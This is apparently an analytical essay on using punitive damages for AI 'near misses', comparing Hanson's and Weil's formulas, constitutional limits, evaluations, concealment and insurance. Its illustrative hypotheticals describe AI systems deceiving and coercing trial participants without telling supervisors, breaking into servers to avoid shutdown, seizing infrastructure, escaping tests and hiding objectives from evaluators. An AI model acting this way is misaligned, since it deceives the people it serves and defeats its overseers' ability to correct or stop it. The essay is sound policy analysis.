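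Hanson also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in the foom scenario, as saying he "could see it actually helping" if governments enforced the rule worldwide.

### Weil's formula

Hanson's formula never asks how likely the catastrophe was. Weil makes that the centre of his own, which he sets out in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*, would be

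*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*).

*N* in this formula is an amount of money, not a count of conditions. The terms are:

- *N*, the expected harm from the catastrophes the developer could never pay for
- *CP*, the plaintiff's own compensatory damages
- *CT*, the total harm of the kind the developer can pay for
- *EP*, the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury
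- *EA*, the average of that elasticity across all the harms in *CT*.

Elasticity here measures how much precautions reduce the risk of catastrophe relative to how much they reduce the plaintiff's expected harm. If precautions that would have halved the plaintiff's expected harm would also have halved the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they would have reduced the catastrophic risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2.

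Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, and instead of telling its human supervisors, it deceives some people and coerces others into taking part. Perhaps a few hundred participants suffer nasty side effects and sue. The system was clearly misaligned, because its developers wanted it to recruit people honestly, but it had learned only to complete the trial.

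The people who deployed this system were lucky that it failed in such a limited way. Its goals may have covered only the trial results, or it may have planned only a short way ahead, so it had no reason to avoid being caught after the trial. But they presumably thought it was aligned when they deployed it, and Weil doubts that they could have been confident any failure would be so limited. If a reasonable person would have put the chance of human extinction at one in a million, Weil would set punitive damages at a millionth of the value of everyone's life. At $10 million per life, that comes to $80 billion, so 400 equally injured patients would each receive $200 million on top of compensation.

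Weil gave a second example on AXRP, a system that scams people on the internet to gather resources and perhaps takes over the server it runs on before someone shuts it down. That system might have had very ambitious goals but lacked the ability to achieve them, or it might have been able to succeed but failed this time.

#### Dividing the award between two plaintiffs

For the hypothetical developer, *N* should be the $9 billion of missing liability. Using the full $10 billion would charge it twice for the $1 billion it already expects to lose in the disaster. The right figure also depends on how much insurance the developer can buy. Weil would have courts start with a low estimate of what is insurable and let developers prove that the amount is higher. A developer that could show a $100 billion policy would face the near-miss calculation only for harms above $100 billion.

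Suppose the developer's system injures two plaintiffs. It breaks into one company's servers to avoid being shut down, which costs the company $10 million. It also makes errors in another company's accounts, which cost that company $40 million. Precautions that reduced the risk of the break-in by a given percentage would have reduced the risk of a catastrophe by the same percentage, so the elasticity for the break-in is 1. Precautions that reduced the risk of the accounting errors by that percentage would have reduced the risk of a catastrophe by only a quarter as much, so the elasticity for the errors is 0.25.

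| | Break-in | Accounting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $10 million | $40 million |
| Share of the $50 million total | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Elasticity | 1 | 0.25 |
| Elasticity divided by the average of 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Punitive damages | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

The average of 0.4 weights each elasticity by the harm: (10 × 1 + 40 × 0.25)/50. Weil writes only "average", but weighting by harm ensures that the awards add up to *N*. A simple average of the two elasticities is 0.625, which would give each plaintiff $2.9 billion and leave more than a third of the $9 billion uncharged.

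The accounting errors did four times as much damage as the break-in, but each plaintiff gets the same amount, so the developer pays four times as much per dollar of harm for the break-in.

### Expected harm or actual harm

Weil defines *CT* as "the total expected practically compensable harm" but later says that estimating it means determining how much harm the system "has actually done". Expected and actual harm are equal if a near miss is certain to happen and its size is known, but otherwise they can differ greatly.

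Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the accident with the two plaintiffs happens and a 90 per cent chance that nothing does. The actual harm, if the accident happens, is $50 million. The expected harm at deployment was $5 million. Dividing by the smaller number gives awards ten times as large:

| | *CT* is actual harm | *CT* is expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of *CT* | $50 million | $5 million |
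| Punitive damages if the accident happens | $9 billion | $90 billion |
| Expected punitive damages at deployment | $0.9 billion | $9 billion |
| Expected liability, including $1 billion from the disaster | $1.9 billion | $10 billion |
| What the developer saves by halving the risk of disaster | $0.95 billion | $5 billion |

(The table leaves out the compensatory damages, which add only $5 million in expectation.)

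Dividing by actual harm charges the developer only a tenth of the missing liability, so the developer would still turn down the $3 billion precaution that halves the risk. Dividing by expected harm makes the precaution worthwhile and gives the same answer as Polinsky and Shavell's rule, which divides the $9 billion by the 10 per cent chance of having to pay.

Weil's stated goal supports the expected version, since he wants developers to expect to pay for roughly the harm they expect to cause. His clinical-trial example fits the actual version, because the awards add up to exactly one millionth of the value of human extinction, with no adjustment for the chance that the trial would have gone smoothly. He may have assumed a near miss was very likely. He told AXRP that his approach needs a high probability of a near miss before the catastrophe.

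The choice also affects whether elasticity changes the total the developer owes. Suppose only the accounting errors happen. If *CT* and *EA* cover only actual injuries, both fractions equal one, and the developer owes the whole $9 billion for an accident that had little to do with the catastrophe. Elasticity would then only determine how the plaintiffs divide the money. It can make some accidents more expensive than others only if the average also covers accidents that might have happened but didn't.

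#### Judging the risk with hindsight

Weil wants juries to base *N* on the risk the developer should have seen when it trained or deployed the system, and mostly to disregard the near miss itself. A near miss is evidence that the system was dangerously misaligned, but it also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it. But Weil allows that the way a system failed may show what its developer should have realised earlier.

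His instruction is fair to developers, but combined with the actual-harm version of *CT* it can remove almost all of the deterrence. The developer in the earlier example thinks there is a 1-in-100 chance that its system has a hidden flaw, and a flawed system has a 1-in-10 chance of causing the disaster. If every flawed system also causes a small accident and no sound system does, a jury that ignores the accident puts the missing liability at $9 billion. The developer has only a 1-in-100 chance of facing that award, so its expected payment is $90 million.

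The jury can fix this in two ways. It can divide the $9 billion by the 1-in-100 chance of a near miss, which gives $900 billion. Or it can use hindsight and, knowing that the system was flawed, put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 and the missing liability at a tenth of $9 trillion, which is also $900 billion. Either way, the developer expects to pay $9 billion, but a jury that did both would award $90 trillion.

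A jury that calculates damages in hindsight doesn't have to estimate how likely the near miss was. But this method makes firms pay the full amount only if the systems that could cause a disaster are also the ones that cause small accidents, and jurors who have just heard about a frightening accident may exaggerate the danger. Dividing by the chance of a near miss works for any system that has some chance of causing one, but it requires an estimate of that chance.

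### How likely a near miss has to be

Dividing by a small probability produces awards that the developer can't pay. The limit that follows does not come from published work. A court can't collect more than the developer's assets, *y*, so the most that a developer can expect to pay for near misses is *r* × *y*. To make up for the missing liability, this must satisfy

*r* × *y* ≥ *p*(*x*)(*h* − *y*).

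The hypothetical developer has $1 trillion and a missing liability of $9 billion, so punitive damages can cover the missing liability only if the chance of a near miss is at least 0.9 per cent. If the chance is lower, the required damages would bankrupt the developer before it had paid them in full, so the judgment-proof problem would remain.

| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | Award the developer can pay | Total expected liability | Saving from halving the risk |
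|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 billion | $90 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 0.9% | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 0.5% | $1.8 trillion | $1 trillion | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | $9 trillion | $1 trillion | $2 billion | $0.5 billion |

The figures in the last column, which assume that the precaution reduces only the chance of the disaster, fall much faster than total liability. At 0.5 per cent, the developer still faces more than half of the harm it should be paying for, which gives it a substantial reason not to deploy. But it has little reason to make the system safer, because halving the risk reduces the award from $1.8 trillion to $900 billion, and the developer could not have paid more than $1 trillion anyway. At 0.1 per cent, near-miss damages do nothing to encourage the precaution.

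A trillion dollars is a generous estimate of what a court could collect. A near miss should damage a developer's share price less than a disaster would, but the developer would still have to pay the award from cash, borrowing or new shares. If it could raise only $236 billion, the earlier estimate of Anthropic's cash, the chance of a near miss would have to be at least 3.8 per cent.

The minimum chance of a near miss also rises with the expected harm. In Weil's earlier example of a system that might kill a million people or everyone, the missing liability is about $81 billion, nearly all of it from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Punitive damages against a developer with $1 trillion could cover that only if the chance of a near miss were at least 8.1 per cent. If the chance of extinction is more than about 1 in 80,000, the expected harm exceeds $1 trillion, and the damages would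 fall short even if a near miss were certain to happen. Weil recognises this problem for systems that come very close to catastrophe. He told AXRP that if a failed takeover had had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, the award would be too large to pay.

Near-miss damages therefore work best for a developer with a lot of money, a modest chance of causing a catastrophe and a much higher chance of causing a smaller accident first. They do not reduce a risk that would produce no near misses.

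#### One near miss or several

The rule is easier to apply to a system that is likely to cause several small accidents, because a court can spread the punitive damages among them. If the hypothetical developer's system were certain to cause ten, the court could award $0.9 billion for each. Weil said on AXRP that one likely near miss per system is enough in principle, and that there may never be a near miss if developers expect to be liable and act accordingly. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, thought ten would be much better than one, since some victims never sue and juries' decisions vary.

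Large awards also weaken Weil's argument that juries can make big mistakes as long as they aren't biased, because a developer can't pay more than it has. Suppose the right award is $900 billion, but half of juries would award $300 billion and the other half $1.5 trillion. The average is correct, but if the developer can pay only $1 trillion, it expects to pay $650 billion after a near miss, about 28 per cent too little.

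### Which formula asks for less and rewards more

Hanson told Weil that he wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. A jury using it would count conditions and measure the harm, but wouldn't need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Legislators would already have set the formula's other values.

The conditions are hard to count. Weil points out that many are matters of degree, so a court might face a system that is "sorta kinda self-improving". An engineer who uses a model to write part of its successor's training code might or might not have met the first condition, and at *F* = 3 meeting it triples the damages. Courts would also have to decide what counts as intentional deception by a machine. Hanson chose strict liability because proper care is so hard to judge, but one of his conditions is negligent monitoring, which requires the jury to judge care anyway.

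Weil's formula needs much more information. A jury would have to estimate the catastrophic risk at deployment, how much precautions against each injury would have changed that risk and, if *CT* means expected harm, everything else that might have gone wrong. Outside evaluators could help with some of this, but Weil concedes that the estimates would be difficult. Mistakes would at least have proportionate effects. A jury that estimates twice the actual risk doubles the award, and an error in one plaintiff's elasticity mostly moves money between plaintiffs.

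Hanson's proposal is more predictable than Weil's. A developer or insurer could work out before deployment that a system is an agent with a wide range of abilities, and that theft and deception would bring the count to four. Under Weil's formula, the award after the same accident could be $9 billion or $90 billion depending on how a court reads one term, even before any expert testifies about the risk.

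The formulas differ most in what they encourage developers to do. Hanson's formula counts every condition equally, so it rewards a developer for avoiding whichever conditions are cheapest to avoid. A system that steals computing time adds as much to the count as one that fights its owner for control. Better monitoring usefully lowers the award. But suppose the hypothetical developer spends $3 billion on stronger confinement that halves the chance of the disaster, and a smaller accident with the same five conditions happens anyway. The developer still owes $3.6 billion, the same as it would have owed without the precaution.

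With a 10 per cent chance of that accident, the developer expects to pay about $0.36 billion, or 4 per cent of its missing liability. Legislators could raise *F* to 5.7 to bring the award to the necessary $90 billion, but the same *F* would produce an award of about $17 trillion for an equally harmful accident that met all eight conditions. Weil is right to object that the formula is "fairly arbitrary" in this respect, because the number of conditions is a poor guide to the size of the risk. An *F* of 5.7 might be too high for some systems and too low for others.

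Under Weil's formula, anything that lowers the catastrophic risk lowers the award, provided the developer can prove it to a jury. That includes waiting six months for better safety tools, which would not appear on a checklist of a system's features. Weil also says that a developer cannot reduce its expected punitive damages by preventing small accidents without lowering the catastrophic risk, unless it eliminates small accidents completely. That is true if *CT* means expected harm, because the award per accident rises as accidents become rarer. If *CT* means actual harm, halving the chance of a near miss halves the expected punitive damages even if the catastrophe remains just as likely. A developer would then have a good reason to make its system's small failures rarer, or to hide them, without making the system safer.

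Expected harm is therefore the better reading, although it requires larger awards and more guesswork. Courts would have trouble with both, and the Constitution also limits punitive damages. Weil's framework still includes punitive damages for uninsurable risks, alongside strict liability and compulsory insurance, according to a Harvard College (2026) announcement for a February talk.

Filan suggested a compromise: researchers would spend a year devising a simple formula like Hanson's that gave results close to those of Weil's. Weil liked the idea but thought judges were unlikely to impose a formula on juries. He thought an expert could present one at trial, or legislators could write one into a statute and amend it as knowledge improved. The conditions would need different weights, based on evidence about how much each raises the risk of a catastrophe. Weil didn't think anyone had the technical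 knowledge to set those weights yet.

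## Obstacles to near-miss damages in court and in practice

In the hypothetical, the developer's system broke into a company's servers and caused the company a $10 million loss. Under today's law, the company would almost certainly not collect the $4.5 billion it would be owed under Weil's formula. It would first have to prove that the developer acted with malice or recklessness. Even then, the Constitution limits how far punitive damages can exceed the company's loss.

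### What counts as recklessness

The Second Restatement allows punitive damages for conduct that is outrageous because it shows an evil motive or reckless indifference to other people's rights. AI developers rarely want anyone to get hurt, so victims would usually have to prove recklessness. Weil told AXRP that recklessness means doing something even a normally unreasonable person wouldn't do. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, victims also need clear and convincing evidence. They must show that a senior person at the company took part in or approved the misconduct, so an engineer's private worries would not be enough.

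A developer that knowingly accepted a grave risk might meet this test, but knowledge alone may not be enough. Under the Third Restatement, someone who knows of a danger is reckless if taking a precaution against it would be so easy, compared with the danger, that failing to do so shows indifference. Suppose the developer's executives know about the 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people and refuse a $50 million precaution that would halve it. A jury could easily call that indifference, because the precaution would prevent $5 billion in expected harm. If the precaution costs $3 billion, refusing it is still negligent by Learned Hand's test, but much harder to call reckless.

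A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000 has a better defence, because by its own estimate the $3 billion precaution would prevent only $50 million in expected harm. Victims could still win by showing that the developer knew facts that made the larger risk obvious, but that would be hard to prove when experts' estimates of AI risk differ by orders of magnitude.

The recklessness condition gives developers a reason not to investigate the dangers of their systems. Ramakrishnan points out that a company's safety research can help it prove reasonable care, but can also help victims prove that it knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have the same incentive not to investigate, but regulators can require them to test their products. He argues that AI developers have no comparable regulator, so they are under less pressure to investigate.

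Weil would drop the condition. The developer's missing liability is $9 billion whether its executives were callous or merely mistaken, and he thinks the main purpose of punitive damages is to add deterrence when compensatory damages provide too little. He acknowledges that many lawyers see punitive damages as an expression of society's disapproval, which is hard to justify against a company that did nothing blameworthy. Criminal law does punish people for harm that didn't happen, and Weil gives the example of attempted murder, which carries a longer sentence than assault. But the example only partly supports him, because the longer sentence depends on the attacker's intent.

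Weil doesn't expect courts to take his advice, since they haven't taken Polinsky and Shavell's. He has more hope for legislation, although he concedes that new tort statutes almost always limit liability and that some state legislators are afraid to oppose the technology industry. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that his proposal would require a major change across all of tort law. Weil expects the effects outside AI to be small, because regulation has already displaced tort law in many areas with catastrophic risks. A statute could also apply the new rule only to AI.

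### The Supreme Court's limits

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court interprets this as a ban on grossly excessive punitive damages. The Court applied this ban leniently at first. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), an oil and gas company tried to cheat a smaller company out of royalties. The victim's only loss was $19,000 in legal costs, but the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages, partly because the scheme could have cost the victim millions.

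Justice Stevens's opinion in *TXO* borrowed an example from a West Virginia court in which a man fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably award thousands of dollars in punitive damages. This example is very close to Weil's idea of a near miss.

Three years later, in *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court struck down a punitive award as excessive for the first time. BMW had not told Ira Gore, an Alabama buyer, that it had repainted his new car. A jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, which Alabama's Supreme Court cut to $2 million. The US Supreme Court held that this was still too much. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct, which in Alabama were at most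 $2,000.

*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) came closest to setting a numerical limit. State Farm had refused to settle claims against a customer over a fatal car accident, and he was left with a judgment far above his insurance cover. Utah's courts awarded $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court reversed, saying that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and that when compensation is already substantial, punitive damages may be limited to an equal amount. It said higher ratios may be allowed when especially bad conduct causes only a small loss or when the injury is hard to detect.

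In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, although they may consider that harm when deciding how reprehensible the conduct was. The plaintiff, a smoker's widow, had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. After the ruling, Oregon's Supreme Court upheld the same award on other grounds, and the US Supreme Court let it stand. In *Exxon v. Baker* (2008), the US Supreme Court cut the punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill from $2.5 billion to $507.5 million, equal to the compensation. The Court decided *Exxon* under maritime law, so the decision doesn't limit awards in ordinary state cases.

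The company in the break-in example lost $10 million, and these ratios would give it very different awards:

| Ratio of punitive damages to compensation | Award | Share of the $4.5 billion required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (*Exxon*) | $10 million | 0.2% |
| 9 to 1 (the highest single-digit ratio) | $90 million | 2% |
| 97 to 1 (*Philip Morris*) | $970 million | 22% |
| 450 to 1 (Weil's formula) | $4.5 billion | 100% |
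| 526 to 1 (*TXO*) | $5.3 billion | 117% |

At a ratio of 9 to 1, the company with the accounting errors would receive another $360 million, so the developer would pay $450 million for both injuries, or 5 per cent of its $9 billion in missing liability. If the developer halved the chance of the disaster, the total required by the formula would fall from $9 billion to $4.5 billion, but the developer would still owe $450 million. A binding limit on the ratio therefore removes the developer's reward for making the disaster less likely.

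#### Counting what might have happened

A plaintiff's best precedent is *TXO*, where the Court compared the award with the potential harm. But in *Philip Morris*, the Court explained that this meant potential harm to the plaintiff. A court therefore can't count the million people who might have died when it compares the award with the harm, though a jury could consider them when judging how badly the developer behaved.

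The company could argue that the disaster would have destroyed it too. If it was worth $500 million, nine times that potential loss would be the $4.5 billion it needs. But a court might reply that the company had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing that $500 million, so its potential loss was worth $500,000, less than it actually lost. The potential harm in *TXO* was the harm that would probably have followed if the scheme had worked.

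People who are physically injured would have a stronger case. In Weil's 2024 version of the clinical trial, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the system had a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times their compensation. But if the drug could easily have killed them, a court might compare each award with a potential loss of $10 million, and the ratio would be only 2 to 1. The Constitution might therefore allow large awards for a dangerous drug trial but not for a break-in, even if the break-in came closer to a catastrophe.

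#### What a statute could change

The constitutional limits exist partly because defendants deserve fair notice of how severe a punishment could be. Weil thinks a statute that warned developers about near-miss damages might address much of this concern. The statute could also set a large civil penalty for creating uninsurable risk, which would give judges a comparison more favourable to large damages awards than the $2,000 penalty in *Gore*.

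Legislators could go further and set the award themselves. In 1919, the Supreme Court upheld a $75 penalty awarded to a passenger whom a railway had overcharged by 66 cents. The penalty was about 114 times her loss, but the Court reasoned that a legislature may match a penalty to the public wrong instead of the private injury. That principle suits near-miss damages well, though today's Court might not extend it from a $75 penalty to one of $4.5 billion.

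Congress would be in a stronger position than a state. *State Farm* limits a state's power to punish conduct elsewhere, and most of the people an AI disaster might kill would live outside any one state.

### Proving a risk that never materialised

Even a generous ratio wouldn't help if juries couldn't estimate the missing liability. Weil proposes in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that experts use *model evaluations*, which test what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. For each way the system could cause a catastrophe, they would estimate the chance that it has the necessary capabilities and the chance that it would cause the catastrophe if it had them. Multiplying the two gives the risk from that scenario, and adding the risks across scenarios gives a lower bound on the total.

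Suppose experts think there is a 10 per cent chance that the hypothetical developer's system could disable a national power grid, and a 1-in-200 chance that it would do so if it could. The risk from that scenario is 1 in 2,000. If another scenario adds a risk of 1 in 4,000 and each scenario would do $10 trillion of harm, the developer's missing liability is at least $6.75 billion. The real figure of $9 billion is higher because it includes scenarios the experts didn't consider.

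The sum is a lower bound only if the experts haven't overestimated any scenario or counted the same disaster twice. They would also struggle to measure very small risks. Even if a system behaved well in 600 independent, realistic tests, they could be 95 per cent confident only that it misbehaves less than once in 200 attempts. Showing that it misbehaves less than once in a million attempts would take three million such tests.

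#### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests are better evidence of what models can do than of what they would do. In April 2026, as Ramakrishnan notes, Anthropic announced that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. A plaintiff could use such a result to argue that a similar model could have attacked a power grid. The result wouldn't show how likely the model was to attack without being asked, or how many people an attack would have killed.

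The Hugging Face break-in is evidence of how the model behaves, but OpenAI ran that test without its usual filters, so the rate of misconduct may be different in ordinary use. A test that found no misconduct would also prove little if the model had recognised that it was being tested or was hiding its objectives.

Victims may also struggle to find experts willing to testify. According to Ramakrishnan, many leading independent evaluators were founded and largely staffed by people from the big AI companies, some of whom probably still own shares in those companies. The evaluators also depend on the companies for voluntary access to models. A statute could help by letting judges appoint evaluators and order developers to give them access.

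#### Keeping hindsight out

Weil wants the risk judged as it looked before the accident, because otherwise a developer that took a small risk and was unlucky would pay as if it had knowingly taken a large one. A court could give the experts a saved copy of the model and the developer's earlier records without telling them how the system failed. Weil would let them use the accident to choose which scenarios to examine, but not to estimate how likely each one was. But each extra scenario increases the total, so hindsight could raise the award without changing any single estimate. The court should therefore also ask whether a careful developer would have examined each scenario before deployment.

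Some critics say nobody can estimate such risks. Weil replies that any AI policy requires an estimate, and that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. It is hard to claim all of that advantage while telling the jury's experts to ignore the failure, though the jury may still learn from the failure which warning signs the developer missed.

A court would also have to put a price on deaths. Weil told AXRP that tort law ignores what a life was worth to the person who lost it, so damages for a quick and painless human extinction would strictly be zero, because nobody would be left with a loss. He thinks courts would avoid this result, but a statute could settle the matter by setting a figure such as $10 million per life.

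### Are noisy awards good enough?

Weil's argument that juries only need to be right on average fails when some awards are more than the developer can pay. It also depends on the developer caring only about the average award and on the case reaching a jury.

Executives may care about more than the average award, because they could lose their jobs over an unusually large one. They might then take more care than the expected award justifies, or hold back a system that was worth releasing. Shareholders who own stock in many companies have less reason to worry about a large award against one of them.

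Large awards can also harm a company beyond the sum it pays. Rhee argues in *A financial economic theory of punitive damages* that economists have paid too much attention to the average award and too little to rare, enormous ones. When liability is catastrophic, he says, punitive damages deter too much even at single-digit ratios to compensatory damages, because the company also bears the costs of financial distress. For example, if a $90 billion award would cost an AI developer another $20 billion by scaring off lenders and customers, a court that wanted the developer to lose $90 billion in total would need to award only about $70 billion.

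Ramakrishnan warns that a developer close to insolvency may "gamble for resurrection" by taking new risks to try to earn enough to survive. Paying $900 billion after a near miss would leave the hypothetical developer with $100 billion. Its expected liability for another 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster would then fall from $1 billion to $100 million. A court that set the right damages for one dangerous system could therefore make the developer more likely to build another.

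#### Bargaining before the verdict

Most lawsuits settle, and uncertainty about the verdict can lower the amount plaintiffs accept. Suppose each of Weil's 100 clinical-trial participants has a 10 per cent chance of winning $200 million in punitive damages and otherwise wins none. The average award is the correct $20 million, but many participants would rather take $5 million now. If they all did, the developer would pay $500 million instead of $2 billion, even though jury awards would have been right on average.

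Lawyers or investors who can afford to lose some cases may help victims hold out for more money. Rhee finds that companies usually have the advantage in ordinary cases because the most they are likely to lose is modest, and that limiting punitive damages to a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages increases that advantage.

A defendant may pay far less than a jury awards. In 1985, a Texas jury ordered the oil company Texaco to pay its rival Pennzoil $10.5 billion, including $3 billion in punitive damages, for interfering with a takeover. Texaco went bankrupt in 1987, and the companies settled for $3 billion.

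*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* doubts that such an indirect and noisy signal would make developers more careful, and prefers to charge them for the risk in advance. The objection is weaker for awards of a few billion dollars against a rich developer, because those awards could average out over several cases. It is much stronger for a single award of hundreds of billions, which the formula can require when near misses are rare.

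### Hiding the warning without removing the danger

A developer can avoid near-miss damages by making its systems safer or by making their failures harder to see. Weil told AXRP that a developer whose tests reveal misalignment might train the model not to repeat that failure, which would be cheap but almost certainly wouldn't fix the underlying problem. The developer could instead undo some of the training and start again, or wait for better safety tools. Weil wants liability to make these more expensive choices worthwhile, but he worries that developers would eliminate the small accidents and leave the catastrophic risk in place.

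His answer relies partly on the elasticity term in his formula, which puts most of the award on injuries that are hard to prevent without also making a catastrophe less likely, and little on injuries that developers can easily prevent on their own. If developers can train away every visible failure separately, no near miss has a high elasticity, and there is no injury for which a large award would help prevent a catastrophe. Weil wrote in 2024 that he saw no strong reason to expect this problem, but that it might call for other policies if it arose.

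He also relies on the award rising as near misses become rarer, and this fails when the developer runs out of money. Suppose the developer could spend $10 million to train away its system's visible failures without changing the chance of the disaster:

| Chance of a near miss | Award the formula requires | Award the developer can pay | Expected near-miss damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no extra training) | $90 billion | $90 billion | $9 billion |
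| 1% | $900 billion | $900 billion | $9 billion |
| 0.1% | $9 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

The developer saves nothing in punitive damages if the training reduces the chance of a near miss to 1 per cent. Reducing the chance to 0.1 per cent saves the developer $8 billion but does not lower the expected number of deaths from the disaster.

A 9-to-1 limit would make this problem worse. The developer could owe at most $450 million in punitive damages for the two injuries. Reducing the chance of a near miss from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would save the developer about $40 million, which is more than the cost of the training. The $3 billion precaution that halves the chance of the disaster would save the developer nothing in punitive damages.

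#### Concealment and incident reports

Developers might also hide accidents that have already happened. Suppose victims would be certain to win $9 billion if they learned what had injured them, but would have only a 50 per cent chance of finding out if the developer kept quiet. Concealment would then save the developer $4.5 billion on average. To cancel that advantage, courts would have to award $18 billion when a concealed accident was discovered.

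Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider extra damages for developers that harm someone and fail to disclose it, or fail to take reasonable steps to discover it. Developers could also owe extra damages if they hadn't hired independent investigators, and their directors and officers could be personally liable for that failure after a catastrophe. He doubts that such measures would fully overcome developers' incentive not to look for problems, and he wants regulators or independent experts to check that they investigate.

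A legal duty to report incidents would help with near misses that tort law doesn't cover. If a model escapes from a test and its developer stops it before it harms anyone, nobody can sue for damages, although the escape may reveal as much danger as the break-in did. Reports from many developers would also help juries estimate how often a type of system causes small accidents, a figure they need to set the award.

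Developers will report less if every report becomes evidence against them. The United States deals with this in aviation by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. Similar protection would make sense for AI incidents that hurt nobody. When somebody does get hurt, the victim needs to know whose system was responsible. Hugging Face, for example, did not know this at first.

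### Who should receive the money

Like Hanson, Weil has proposed sending some of the punitive damages to someone other than the plaintiff. A fund for AI safety research would be an obvious recipient. Plaintiffs still need a reason to sue, but even 1 per cent of a $4.5 billion award is $45 million, which would be plenty for a company that lost $10 million.

However, splitting the award can encourage low settlements. Suppose the company suing the developer would keep 40 per cent of the $4.5 billion, or $1.8 billion, and the state would take the rest. If the company could keep all of a settlement, it would be better off accepting any offer above $1.8 billion, and the developer could save up to $2.7 billion at the state's expense. Legislators could prevent this by giving the state a share of settlements or requiring its consent to them.

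Giving the government a share may also create a constitutional problem. In 1989, the Supreme Court ruled that the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines doesn't apply to punitive damages when the government neither brings the case nor receives any of the money. It didn't decide whether the ban applies when the government takes a share. A developer could argue that such an award is partly a fine, and that a $4.5 billion fine for a $10 million injury is excessive. Sending the money to an independent fund might weaken that argument, but a court could still treat the fund as part of the government.

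### Can developers insure against punitive damages?

American states disagree about whether companies may insure against punitive damages. California and New York generally forbid it, because a company that can pass its punishment on to an insurer hasn't really been punished. Georgia, Delaware and some other states allow it. Some large companies get round the bans by buying cover abroad, often in Bermuda.

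The usual reason for banning insurance against punitive damages is weaker for near-miss damages. If a developer owed near-miss damages even without malice or recklessness, they would work more like a price for risk than a punishment. An insurer that charged riskier developers more would preserve much of the incentive to reduce risk. A statute that created near-miss damages would have to allow insurance explicitly, because courts might otherwise apply the old bans to any damages called "punitive".

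Insurance could cover only part of the largest awards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion of liability as fully or almost fully insurable. That amount would cover less than a quarter of a $90 billion award.

The form of the policy would also affect whether a developer gets a lower premium for reducing the risk of disaster. If halving that risk cut the award from $90 billion to $45 billion, an insurer covering the first $20 billion would still pay $20 billion and have no reason to lower its premium. An insurer covering a fifth of any award would pay $9 billion instead of $18 billion. With a 10 per cent chance of a near miss, its expected cost would fall by $0.9 billion, and it could pass that saving on to the developer through a lower premium.

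## Insurance, minimum assets and other people who can be made to pay

Courts are unlikely to award near-miss damages on the scale that Weil's formula requires. Legislators could instead make developers buy insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets before they deploy a system. They could also extend liability to owners, lenders and executives.

### Why a developer won't insure itself fully

Insurance pays a bankrupt firm's victims but does little for the firm, which would have lost everything anyway. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) gives the example of a person with $10,000 who has a 10 per cent chance of causing $50,000 of harm. Without insurance, his expected cost is $1,000. If he buys $1,000 of cover at a fair premium of $100, he still loses his remaining $9,900 if there is an accident, so his expected cost, including the premium, rises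 to $1,090.

The hypothetical developer has the same problem. A fair premium for $10 billion of cover against its 1-in-1,000 disaster would be $10 million. In return, the developer would have $10 million less to lose if the disaster happened, which is worth $10,000 to it.

Developers do insure against smaller claims, because they would otherwise have to pay them themselves. Their business customers also practically require them to carry general liability and cyber insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 article by Cristian Trout.

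A legal duty to insure makes people pay now for harm they might cause later. Suppose someone with $100,000 has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. His expected payment is only $1,000, because he can't pay more than he has. Shavell calculates that if the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. If his insurer rewards care, reducing the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $500 in premiums, compared with an expected saving of $100 without insurance.

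### When insurers can't observe care

Suppose a start-up, smaller than the hypothetical developer, has $1 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $20 billion of harm, and a $6 million precaution would halve that chance. If the law required the start-up to buy $19 billion of insurance, its victims would receive almost everything they were owed.

| | No insurance | Insurer can observe care | Insurer can't observe care |
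|---|---|---|---|
| Premium without the precaution | None | $19 million | $19 million |
| Premium with the precaution | None | $9.5 million | $19 million |
| What the precaution saves the start-up | $0.5 million | $10 million | $0.49 million |
| Takes the precaution | No | Yes | No |
| Deploys if deployment is worth more than | $1 million | $16 million | $20 million |

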